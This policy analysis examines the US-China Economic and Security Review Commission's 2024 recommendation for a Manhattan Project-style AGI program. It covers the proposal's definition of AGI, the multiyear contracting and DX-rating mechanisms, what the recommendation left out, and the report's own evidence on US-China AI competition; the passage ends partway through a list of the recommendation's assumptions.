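# The 2024 US–China Commission recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI

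## The Commission and the ideas behind its proposal

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member bipartisan body that advises Congress, released its *2024 Report to Congress*. In the first of ten key recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

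The recommendation had no legal force, because the Commission cannot pass laws, fund programs or give orders to agencies. But it had now put an idea that had circulated mainly among people who work on AI into an official document addressed to the presiding officers of the House and Senate.

### The Commission's job and its powers

Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000, through that year's defense authorization act. In a ChinaTalk podcast interview, *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken recalled that lawmakers were then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and approving permanent normal trade relations with it. Kuiken, who earlier advised Senator Chuck Schumer on national security, said they wanted somebody to monitor both China and the executive branch afterwards.

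The statute, reproduced in the Commission's *Charter*, requires the members to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. They must send Congress a report by 1 December each year, in classified and unclassified versions, with recommendations for Congress, the President or both. The report must cover eleven subjects, including China's military planning, its cyber operations and the adequacy of US export controls. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, but several of the subjects are closely related to it.

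The top Republican and the top Democrat in each chamber of Congress each choose three commissioners, so the seats are split evenly between the parties. Members serve two-year terms, according to the Commission's *Fact Sheet*, and each has one vote. They hold security clearances, call hearings and can request information from the Defense Department or the CIA.

The Commission can recommend policies but cannot put them into effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a survey by Congress's research staff, describes policy commissions in general as bodies that study and recommend but "lack the power to implement their recommendations". Critics cited in the survey complain that decision-makers mostly ignore the advice. Congress occasionally gives a commission's draft legislation a "fast track" to a vote, but this Commission's Charter contains no such provision.

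Kuiken and his fellow commissioner Leland Miller are more positive about the Commission's usefulness. Miller told ChinaTalk that while most of Washington works on today's problems, the Commission looks for future ones. Kuiken credited it with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill directed at Chinese biotechnology companies, which had not passed when he spoke. He also mentioned the screening of American investment in China, but did not distinguish the Commission's ideas from those of members of Congress. Miller conceded that Congress had not yet given such screening a lasting basis.

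### How the 2024 report came together

The Commission held six public hearings for the 2024 report, with 59 witnesses from government, business, universities and research institutes. One hearing covered current and emerging technologies. The other five covered unsafe consumer goods, the Middle East, trade and investment strategy, China's stockpiling for a possible conflict, and its means of keeping US forces out of a war in the region. Commissioners also traveled to Taiwan and Japan and visited three US military commands.

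The Commission also received briefings, some of them classified, from executive agencies, the intelligence community, foreign officials and outside experts. In the letter accompanying the report, the Commission's chairman, Robin Cleveland, and vice chair, Reva Price, say the topics included European views of China, the climate for American business in Hong Kong, and Chinese overhead surveillance. None of these examples concerns AI, but the list is clearly incomplete. The report covers information up to 11 October 2024.

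The resulting report had ten chapters and 32 recommendations, and was mostly about subjects other than AGI. Commissioners singled out ten recommendations as "key", including the AGI program, an end to duty-free entry for online purchases under $800, the repeal of China's permanent normal trade relations, and restrictions or a ban on imports of advanced humanoid robots from Chinese-controlled companies.

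All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report and send it to Congress, but this is weak evidence of how many of them wanted an AGI program. They were voting on the whole document, and a member who doubted one of its 32 recommendations had good reason to approve it anyway. Unanimous votes also seem to be fairly common for the Commission. Price (2025), in *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price*, introduced the following year's report as unanimous "once again" and attributed this to the members' commitment to a bipartisan approach.

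The selection of the ten key items is better evidence of support for the AGI item. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Chairman Robin Cleveland*, said that commissioners had voted on those ten as particularly important, so the AGI item must have had some backing of its own. The extent of that backing is unclear because neither her statement nor the letter to Congress gives a vote count for any single recommendation. It is also unclear whether the numbering reflects priority. The Commission described all ten as particularly significant without saying that they were listed in order of importance, although Kuiken later called the AGI program its "number one recommendation".

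Neither of the two leaders presented the proposal as the report's centerpiece in her remarks on release day. Cleveland mentioned AI once, in a list with semiconductors, quantum technologies and biotechnology. Her summary of the technology recommendations included export controls, controls on imported communications technology, reviews of outbound investment and coordination with partners, but not AGI. Price (2024), in *Opening Statement of Vice Chair Reva Price*, covered security and foreign affairs and did not mention AI. Both statements were short, with questions to follow, and the omissions do not show that either leader opposed the proposal. The push came from particular members. Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues, and he told ChinaTalk that commissioners Jacob Helberg and Cliff Sims had worked on it with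 him.

### AGI, compute and the idea of a race

People define AGI differently. The Commission set a very high bar that included surpassing the best human minds at every task. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, described AGI as technology that can complete complex knowledge work at or above a human level. A system that does the work of a competent analyst or programmer could meet that description and still fall well short of the best mathematician alive. Two officials might therefore agree that AGI is a few years off but expect quite different events. Superintelligence refers to AI much smarter than any person.

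Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It depends on specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that powers both. A government that wants to speed up AI development has to deal with construction, power supply and chip manufacturing as well as with researchers, so the Commission's proposal covered cloud and data center companies along with AI developers.

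The proposal also depends on the idea that the United States and China are in a race, which one side wins by building AGI first. Kuiken told Axios it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". This view assumes that China is also trying to build AGI, and that whoever builds it first gains a lasting benefit, known as a first-mover advantage, which the other side can't erase by catching up a few months later. If either assumption is wrong, the argument for a crash program loses much of its urgency, though other arguments for government involvement might still hold.

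### What the Manhattan Project was

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946. The Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District for it, under the command of Major General Leslie Groves. The Department of Energy traces its origins to that district in *The Manhattan Project*. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion in the money of the time. Scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley did much of the research, and contractors carried out most of the work. Oak Ridge in Tennessee supplied enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and the University of California's laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and assembled the bombs. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the remoteness of these sites helped keep the work secret. More than 90 percent of the money went into factories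 and the production of fissile material, and less than 10 percent into developing and making the weapons.

People discussing the proposal emphasized different features of the Manhattan Project. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had both worked by contracting with industry, and that an AGI project would have to do the same with AI companies. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters story from the day of the release, likewise described the original as a collaboration between the government and the private sector. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a critical article published by Obsolete the same day, cited a social media comment that found it telling that the commissioners had not called for an "Apollo Project". Apollo was also a race with a rival power, but its goal was a public moon landing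 rather than a bomb.

### From a recommendation to a law

Before the recommendation could become a program, a member of Congress would first have to introduce it as a bill or add it to a larger one. Measures like this usually go into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which Kuiken described as full of China policy every year.

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that Congress must decide separately whether to fund what it authorizes. An authorization gives the government legal authority to act, for instance by creating a program or an agency. An appropriation permits an agency to commit money and make payments from the Treasury. An authorization alone provides no funds, even when it contains a dollar figure. Lawmakers often write that a certain sum is "authorized to be appropriated", and under House and Senate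 rules that figure acts as a ceiling on later spending bills but does not oblige anyone to spend the money.

The House Appropriations Committee's *The Appropriations Committee* illustrates the two steps with a Navy example. The Armed Services Committee might authorize a new Navy program, and the Appropriations Committee then decides how much money, if any, it gets. The yearly funding cycle starts with the President's budget request, due in early February, and goes through hearings, 12 subcommittees and votes in both chambers before the President can sign a spending bill. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, separate the two steps, so Congress sometimes funds programs it never authorized. It can also authorize a program without funding it. The AGI recommendation calls for both steps with the words "establish and fund."

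A President can act without a new law, because departments can sign contracts, set priorities and reorganize their work under powers and budgets that Congress has already granted. Kuiken told Axios that the Commission had "sort of left" the contracting to the executive branch. But the Constitution forbids drawing money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and by Saturno's account an executive order alone does not count as an authorization under House rules. An administration could begin an AGI project with existing funds, but it could hardly build one on the scale of the Manhattan Project unless Congress paid for it. Kuiken, who had spent two decades on congressional staffs, said "None of these things run on fairy dust" when he discussed the Commission's later proposals on ChinaTalk.

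### The setting in 2024

People were already discussing a government AGI project when the commissioners took up the idea. The 2025 report *America's Superintelligence Project* says that people in Silicon Valley had talked about one for years and that Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider public. He had worked on OpenAI's team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading. In its fourth chapter, *The Project*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that he was mainly describing what would happen, whether people liked it or not.

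He clearly also thought it should happen. He argued that private labs could not keep Chinese spies away from their models, and that no chief executive should hold that much power outside a proper chain of command. Competition might also push the companies to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, when they needed to slow down. He wanted the government to win the race against authoritarian states, then use its lead to enforce a nonproliferation regime. He imagined something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to outright nationalization, or a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, with trillions of dollars from Congress. He noted that Congress and even the Vice President had not known about the Manhattan Project, and wrote that this secrecy was probably not worth repeating.

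Aschenbrenner guessed that US officials would start asking whether they needed an "AGI Manhattan Project" around 2026 or 2027. The Commission recommended one less than six months after his essay came out. The timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the essay influenced the Commission. When Kuiken told Axios how he raised the idea, he focused on the danger of being surprised by Chinese progress and did not mention the essay. Kannegieter had already argued in August 2024 that the essay's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, most of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure were holding up, while the political ones mostly were not. The labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated trillions, though the deadline for the predicted government project had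 not yet passed.

The other circumstance was the election of 5 November 2024, two weeks before the report came out, in which voters chose Donald Trump to succeed Joe Biden. The report covers information only up to 25 days before the vote. On the day of its release, Cleveland spoke of a "political transition" and hoped that incoming officials would take up the recommendations. Congress had about six weeks left in its term when it received the report, so any serious attempt to act on the AGI proposal would fall to the next Congress and the incoming administration.

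## What the recommendation asked Congress to do

The AGI recommendation is about 130 words long and is the first of 32 in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The Commission asked Congress for an AGI program and defined AGI. To get the program started, it recommended that Congress let agencies sign long contracts with AI companies, and that it put AI orders ahead of other customers' orders at American suppliers.

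In the opening sentence the Commission dedicated its "Manhattan Project-like program" to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. "Racing" would make competition part of the program's purpose. The Commission did not specify whether "acquiring" meant building the capability, buying it or paying a company for access. Later in the same item it gave the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership". This is a different goal, because after acquiring AGI a country would still have to defend its lead for as long as a rival kept working. The country could also hold the lead through a private company without the government acquiring anything.

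The Commission introduced its two measures with the words "Among the specific actions", so it did not mean them as a complete plan.

### Two thresholds in one definition

The Commission wrote that AGI "is generally defined as" systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and, in the same sentence, that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second threshold is higher. A system that matched competent professionals but not the best mathematicians would meet only the first, so Congress could not tell from this definition whether the United States had acquired AGI.

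Read strictly, the recommendation asked for something close to superintelligence. Its definition of AGI joins two conditions with "and", so a system has to be at least as good as people in general and also beat the best person at every task. The first condition is then redundant, because any system that meets the second also meets the first. But "would surpass" could also be a prediction. In that case AGI means human-level AI, which the Commission expected to outdo the best people once it arrived. This reading would at least explain why the sentence has two parts, but nothing else in the recommendation favors one reading over the other.

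The stricter version is also nearly impossible to verify. A system would fail to qualify if some gifted person still did better at a single task, and no test covers every task. Officials would have to choose which tasks count and which people to compare the system with, and the Commission gave no guidance on either choice.

The word "generally" in the Commission's definition suggests an agreement that did not exist. Others who write about AGI for governments often use a lower threshold. In a hearing transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi describes AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. The Commission's definition does not require such autonomy. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* sets a still lower threshold, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful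 cognitive work. Its forecast that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, uses that definition, not the Commission's.

This ambiguity matters more in a spending program than in an essay. An agency could declare success when its system matched ordinary professionals, or ask for more money because the system had not yet beaten the best ones, and cite the same sentence in either case. The Manhattan Project had a much clearer target because it had to produce a working bomb, and a test explosion could show whether it had.

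Sources differ on whether the Commission wrote that AGI would "surpass" or "usurp" the sharpest human minds. Obsolete quoted "surpass" on the day of the release. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quoted "usurp", as did The Washington Times (2024) a week after the release. The Commission's own publications also differ. The full list of recommendations, the executive summary and the technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, have "surpass", but the web page of *Recommendations* has "usurp".

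"Usurp" looks like a slip, since people usurp thrones and powers rather than minds. The Commission may have corrected the report after publication, but both wordings were circulating within days, and there is no firm evidence of which came first. The threshold is equally high under both wordings.

### Contracts that last for several years

In the first of its two measures, the Commission asked Congress to provide "broad multiyear contracting authority to the executive branch" and "associated funding for ...". The word "leading" favors firms that are already ahead, although "and others" would allow funding for almost anyone.

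The Defense Department normally buys equipment a year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) compares this practice with multiyear procurement, using a hypothetical order for 20 aircraft over five years. Under annual contracting, the department signs a new contract for four aircraft each year, after Congress funds them. Under multiyear procurement, it signs one contract for all 20, though Congress still has to provide the money every year. The manufacturer can then justify training workers or expanding its factory, and the department can buy all the engines in the first year or two. Estimates of the savings mostly fall between 5 and 10 percent, but officials have trouble checking them because they can't observe what the annual contracts would have cost.

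Multiyear contracts are attractive to AI companies. A firm deciding whether to build a large data center for a government customer needs to know that the customer will still be there in the fourth year, and an annual contract offers little assurance of that.

Agencies cannot simply decide to sign longer contracts. The Anti-Deficiency Act prohibits them from making contracts in advance of appropriations. Congress can authorize a multiyear commitment in which only the first year is firm and the government's liability for later years depends on the money becoming available. For the Defense Department, a permanent statute sets the terms. Contracts run for two to five years, and any worth more than $500 million need approval in two separate laws, a defense appropriations act and some other act, usually the NDAA. The price has to be fixed. The department must also show that:

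- the contract would bring significant savings or keep the defense industry stable in a way that annual contracts could not;
- its cost estimates are realistic;
- its need for the item will stay roughly the same throughout;
- the design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive.

Congress has loosened these rules over time. In 2015 it lowered the savings requirement from "substantial" to "significant", and in 2023 it added industrial stability as an alternative justification, after the Pentagon had used multiyear munitions contracts less than senators wanted. Congress still typically approves at most a few programs a year.

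These conditions would be very hard for AGI research to meet. The department usually demonstrates a stable design by building and testing a few of the items, and nobody had built an AGI. An agency could not honestly certify how much computing it would need in the fifth year of a project whose methods might change in the second. A fixed price for an invention is also risky for both sides. Data centers are a better fit because a company can build several to much the same plan, although their chips become outdated quickly. The existing law might therefore have covered some of the compute, but it was unlikely to cover the research.

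"Broad" authority presumably meant relief from some of these rules, but the Commission did not specify which. Congress might have dropped the requirement for approval of each program, allowed longer terms or waived the requirement for a stable design. It would probably also have had to legislate outside this statute, which covers defense contracts, because the Commission wanted the authority for the whole executive branch, which could include the Department of Energy.

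Congress has waived the design test before. In 1997 it let the Navy buy its first four Virginia-class submarines under a single contract, even though the Navy had not begun building the first and could not show that the design was stable. The Navy did not use this method, later called block buy contracting, for ships again until 2010. Block buy contracting has no permanent statute or standing criteria, and the contracts can run for more than five years. But Congress still approves each use, and in 1997 it was approving four submarines of a known class. The Commission's request was much more open-ended, covering a technology with no settled design and no quantity to order.

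Long contracts also make it expensive for the government to change its plans. If Congress withholds the yearly funding, the department has to renegotiate, suspend or terminate the contract, and may owe the company a cancellation penalty. The Congressional Research Service describes this loss of flexibility as a principal potential disadvantage of multiyear procurement. The loss is hard to avoid because the penalty helps give the company the confidence to invest. An AGI program could run into this problem sooner than a shipbuilding program, because a cheaper way of training models might leave the government with more data centers than it needed, or officials might decide to slow the work because of a safety problem.

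### The DX rating

The other measure was for Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A DX rating gives an order priority over others. It brings no funding, although MeriTalk described the measure as giving AI programs top funding and resources.

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the President to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other orders where national defense requires it (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). The President has delegated this power over industrial goods to the Commerce Department, which runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Commerce lets the Defense Department assign priority ratings to its own orders. The Defense Department's *Priorities and Allocations Manual* (2002, last amended in 2018) sets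 out how the department does this.

Priority ratings come in two levels, DO and DX. The Department of Defense (2022) puts DO on the vast majority of its contracts, while only the secretary of defense can approve DX. Where delivery dates conflict, a supplier has to fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated commercial ones. All DX orders rank equally. The main contractor must pass the rating on to its suppliers, so a DX rating on a missile also covers the valves inside it.

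Suppose a supplier makes 100 units a month and has orders for 150 due that month, of which 40 are rated DX, 30 are rated DO and 80 are unrated. The supplier fills the DX orders first, then the DO orders. The unrated buyers get the remaining 30 units and wait for the other 50.

Very few programs have held the rating. The department's December 2022 list has 16 entries. Five are presidential aircraft, and five belong to the nuclear forces (the Trident, Minuteman III and Sentinel missile programs, the B-2 bomber and an airborne command post). The rest are missile defense, missile-warning satellites, an air-to-air missile and three programs identified only by number. None of the named entries is an AI program. Each rating applies to a specific program, and the Navy's purchasing rule, *Priorities and Allocations*, lists the Navy's DX programs individually so that its buyers know when to apply the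 rating. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" is a far less specific category that could cover chips, servers, cooling equipment, transformers, gas turbines and perhaps software.

A program ordinarily has to earn the rating. Part of the armed forces or an associated agency nominates it, explaining what the items are, how the forces will use them, who makes them and where production is likely to get stuck. The Department of Defense sets four conditions:

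- the program is of the highest national defense urgency;
- its schedule needs substantial compression to meet essential defense milestones;
- a DX rating would relieve production problems that the department has identified;
- a DO rating has harmed the schedule or would harm it.

The department also forbids its components from using a DX rating to "attain prestige". The Commission wanted Congress to bypass this process by directing the secretary to grant the rating. Its stated reason was to ensure that the project "receives national priority". It did not identify a shortage that a DO rating had failed to fix.

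Giving a whole ecosystem a DX rating can create more top-priority orders than a supplier can fill. Suppose, in the same example, that all 80 unrated orders come from companies building AI data centers, and the secretary gives them a DX rating. The supplier now has 120 DX orders but can still make only 100 units, so 20 DX orders go unfilled. The 30 DO orders, which are ordinary defense contracts, also go unfilled, although the supplier would have filled all of them before the new rating. Output has not increased, and because an AI company's order now ranks equally with one for a Trident submarine, officials have to resolve conflicts between them case by case.

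Pentagon officials know about this problem. The manual tells them to minimize the number of DX programs so that the system stays effective. Inside Defense reported that Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's acquisition chief in the mid-2000s, removed the rating from more than a dozen weapon programs, leaving seven with it, to make sure the most pressing needs were met.

Several of the department's rules also fit AI badly. It rates orders for computers only when the machines will be integral to something required for military operations, their logistics or work at government-owned facilities. A contractor that wants a rating for its own computers has to show that they are for defense-related work, that it needs them to deliver rated orders on time, and that they have the smallest capacity that will do the job. The last condition fits poorly with training the largest model a company can. For a privately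 funded data center, the Defense Department can sponsor an application, but the Commerce Department has to authorize the rating. Congress could change any of these rules, but it would have to do more than instruct the secretary of defense.

The Defense Production Act applies only to transactions in the United States and its territories, but factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that AI developers use. A DX order would therefore bind the American company that sells a chip but not the Taiwanese company that manufactures it.

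Under Title III of the Act, the government can add capacity by offering loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production of essential goods. If the supplier in the example used a Title III loan to build a second line and doubled its output, it could fill all 150 orders and nobody would need a rating. The Commission did not mention Title III. Its "associated funding" might have had the same effect, depending on how Congress spent it.

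The Defense Production Act, the law behind the rating, has always had an expiry date, so Congress has to keep renewing it. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes an extension from January to September 2026, and *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by that September the date had moved to December. If the Act lapsed, the government could use older laws, but those cover only goods that are exclusively for the armed forces. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, a President would probably have to declare an emergency before giving AGI a DX rating.

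### What the Commission left out

The Commission did not say how much Congress should spend. None of its recommendations asks for a particular appropriation, and Congress would have set the figure anyway. But the only guidance on size was that companies should advance the policy "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal" of leadership. This is circular because it defines the right amount as whatever it takes to lead. The comparison with the Manhattan Project could mean a similar sum after inflation, a similar share of the economy, or simply a large amount.

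The recommendation names no lead agency, whereas the Army ran the Manhattan Project. It mentions the secretary of defense only as the person who would grant the DX rating, and it would give contracting authority to the executive branch in general, which fits Kuiken's later remark that the Commission had left the contracting to that branch. Elsewhere in the same list, the Commission assigned work to specific agencies. It wanted the Department of Health and Human Services to oversee Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies, the White House science office to draw up a supply chain roadmap for quantum technology, and the Pentagon to assess Chinese electronic warfare within 60 days. The AGI item sets no deadline and requires no roadmap or report to Congress.

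The Commission also did not settle who would own the resulting model. The government might own it, as it owned the atomic bombs, or it might pay for the work and let the company keep the model and sell access to anyone it liked. Congress would have to decide this before the government signed the first contract, since ownership affects what the companies would charge and who could give the system orders.

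Although the Manhattan Project was highly secret, the Commission did not ask for classified research, security clearances or government laboratories. The means it chose suggest a less secret project, since they involve commercial companies and a DX list that the Pentagon keeps unclassified. The Commission also did not mention the security of model weights, which are the numbers a developer produces by training a model, and which give anyone who copies them the model itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which cites the Commission's proposal, also cites a RAND finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights.

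This omission from the first recommendation is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own reasoning. If China could steal the weights, the United States would have paid for China's AGI as well. The commissioners were clearly thinking about leaks, because in their fifth recommendation they proposed banning China-based investors from the boards of strategic technology companies, partly to reduce corporate espionage.

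The Commission attached no safety conditions to the AGI program, such as testing before release or a requirement that people be able to correct the system or shut it down. In the same list of recommendations, it asked for faster innovation in commercial space "while maintaining safety as a top priority". The Commission also gave allies no role in the AGI program. On quantum technology, it had suggested working alone or with key international partners, and hoped that the United States would lead "along with key allies and partners".

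These omissions do not show that the commissioners opposed safety rules or cooperation with allies. Their recommendation was a paragraph of advice that congressional staff would have had to turn into a bill with definitions, budgets and limits. But its brevity only partly explains the omissions, since the Commission included such details in other recommendations.

The recommendation also gave Congress no rule for ending the program. The program might reasonably end when it had produced AGI, when the race turned out not to exist, or when the work became too dangerous to continue. The Commission provided for none of these cases, and because its definition of AGI had two thresholds, people could dispute even whether the program had succeeded. The DX rating would have been easier to end, because Pentagon officials must review at least once a year whether each program still needs one.

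## What the report's own analysis of AI competition shows

The AGI recommendation is on page 171 of the 2024 report, near the front of a chapter on emerging technologies and before the analysis. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted about 27 pages to AI, then covered quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and finished with three pages on the implications for the United States. The AI pages have some 250 endnotes and are a good record of what people who followed Chinese technology believed in the autumn of 2024. They believed that the United States led in most of the inputs to AI.

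### Chips, compute and cloud

The American advantage was clearest in chips. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2024 that Chinese companies were about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips, which do the computing in AI. They also trailed in memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia and AMD design the most advanced chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of them, so the Commission credited the lead to "the United States and like-minded countries."

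China was spending heavily to catch up. The Economist Intelligence Unit put state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors at more than $150 billion since 2014, and a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. Yet domestic manufacturers supplied only about 1 percent of the country's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei claimed its Ascend 910B chip performed up to 80 percent as well as Nvidia's A100 in training large language models, but researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that the chip had improved less than Huawei advertised. Huawei also said its next chip would be comparable to Nvidia's newer H100, but the company was having production delays.

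The Commission concluded that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on its own, at least with current technology. It added that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the AI infrastructure the commercial market needs. China might therefore have enough chips for its armed forces even if its companies did not have enough. This is a fair warning about military AI, but it applies much less to AGI, because AGI developers want more chips than any other customers.

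The Commission had less evidence on total compute. Chinese government departments planned to raise the country's computing power from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 in 2025 (one exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second). China's industry ministry ranked the country second to the United States but gave no American figure, and neither did the Commission. The report therefore lacks the ratio between the two totals, which is probably the most useful single number for judging a race to train the largest models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* later estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China.

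The Commission did have figures for cloud computing, in which customers use a provider's machines remotely. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67 percent of the world market, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei held about 8 percent. But the Chinese companies controlled 72 percent of their protected home market and were expanding quickly in Southeast Asia. Market share is at best a rough guide to AI capacity, since companies also rent cloud servers to run websites and store payroll records.

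Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Export controls cover the shipment of a chip but not necessarily its use from abroad. The Commission cited press reports that iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese voice recognition company, was renting access to A100s, and that a company in Australia was running H100s partly for Chinese customers. The US government had several partial remedies but no comprehensive power to restrict this kind of access, and an American AGI program would not have given it that power.

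### Models, data and researchers

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI models seem to conflict. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the New York Times in February 2024 that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said they were at least two years behind. Yet by June some analysts thought Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-4 by some metrics.

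These views differ less than they seem to, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and a company that matched it in June 2024 was about 15 months behind. The analysts also expected OpenAI to release something better soon. The Commission, quoting an analysis for the National Bureau of Asian Research, called comparing models more an art than a science.

Chinese developers owed some of their progress to American companies that publish their models for anyone to use and modify. The New York Times reported that Chinese companies were "relying almost entirely" on such models from the United States. OpenAI could cut off its Chinese users in July 2024 because it kept its models on its own servers, but a company that has published a model can't take it back. The Commission noted that the United States had no policy on what this difference meant for competition with China. Regulation also handicapped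 Chinese developers, who had to test their chatbots on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit thousands more that the chatbots would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The Commission judged that each country had some advantages in data. Chinese technology companies see more of what each user does, online and offline, and the state's surveillance cameras have helped Chinese facial recognition companies. American companies have better-quality data and more varied users. But most of this comparison comes from an article that Matt Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment, published in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. It is doubtful how much of it still applied to large language models, which learn mainly from text.

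The figures on researchers are more recent and more worrying for the United States. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 57 percent of "elite" AI researchers, the top 2 percent, worked in the United States in 2022 and 12 percent in China, compared with 65 percent and less than 3 percent in 2019. Among the top 20 percent, the American share fell from 59 to 42 percent over the same period, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. Any case for urgency in the chapter rests on these numbers, but the AGI recommendation does not mention visas or university places, the usual remedies for a shortage of researchers.

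China also published more AI research, with about 575,000 articles to America's 359,000. The Commission had little faith in this measure because of plagiarism and fraud in Chinese academia, and preferred to count citations. American papers had about 13.3 million citations and Chinese papers 8.8 million. That works out at roughly 37 per American article and 15 per Chinese one, although the article and citation counts date from different months of 2024.

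### Military uses

CSET researchers examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), awarded between April and November 2020. They classified 119 of them, about 6 percent, as directly related to AI. Of these, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles, 17 percent were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and only 4 percent (five contracts) were for command and control. The American military was buying AI for similar purposes.

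The Commission warned against relying too heavily on this sample, which covered only unclassified purchases over eight months and predated ChatGPT. Still, the Commission considered it clear that China was pursuing military AI, and it had other evidence. A Chinese manufacturer was selling an armed, unmanned helicopter that reportedly identifies ships, vehicles and people by itself. Microsoft reported that a group linked to the Communist Party had used AI-generated content in influence operations across 175 websites and 58 languages.

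The PLA also has reasons to be cautious about AI. Party leaders keep tight control over strategic weapons and may not want to defer to a machine's advice. The PLA hasn't fought a recent war that could supply training data, and experts in both countries worry that AI could lead commanders to make hasty decisions during a crisis.

The Commission had good grounds to take these programs seriously. But the programs involve target recognition, image processing, propaganda and maintenance schedules, and a military can get all of these from specialized systems or from language models that already existed in 2024. The programs give the United States a reason to invest in military AI and in defenses against it, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

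### Mistakes in the text

Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, found several errors about AI in the report the day it came out. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. Lovely wrote that the name appears multiple times, but it appears only once in the AI pages. The Commission also called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". Lovely thought this last phrase was a garbled version of a definition by the consultancy McKinsey. He thought the mistakes showed a worrying lack of technical knowledge in a document meant to guide national policy.

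He was probably right about the McKinsey definition. In a footnote nine pages later, the Commission sensibly defined generative AI as algorithms that can create new content. Probably different people drafted the two passages and nobody compared them. There are other signs of hurried editing. The Commission listed 33, 28 and 22 overseas data center zones for the three big Chinese cloud companies but gave the total as 81 instead of 83. A list of obstacles to AI in Chinese military decision-making directly follows a sentence about its benefits, as if a line were missing.

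One reader objected that these errors were beside the point, because people can know very little about the details and still see that AGI would matter enormously if it arrived. The reader added that picking at slips makes a sensible discussion harder. Lovely answered that these were basic factual errors, and that a commission proposing an arms race in AI should have had someone who knew there was no ChatGPT-3 read the draft.

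Both have a point. None of the errors changes a finding about chips or researchers, and no argument for the AGI program depends on what OpenAI is. But the errors do suggest that few people with technical knowledge checked the AI pages closely, which is a reason to be careful with the Commission's unsourced claims. Lovely also made an error, though it doesn't affect his argument. He wrote that the whole report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but the technology chapter alone has 626 endnotes.

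His more serious criticism was that the report mentions AGI only a few times, always in the sections that recommend racing to build it. The pages on AI support this. They never use the terms "AGI" or "general intelligence", and the three pages of implications don't mention AGI either.

### What the recommendation takes for granted

The Commission never set out an argument leading from its analysis to the AGI program, so readers have to reconstruct one. A crash program to win a race to AGI makes sense if:

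- AGI is attainable soon;
- the country that builds it first gains a lasting advantage;
- China is trying to build it;
- private companies will not get there fast enough by themselves;
- people can control the result.

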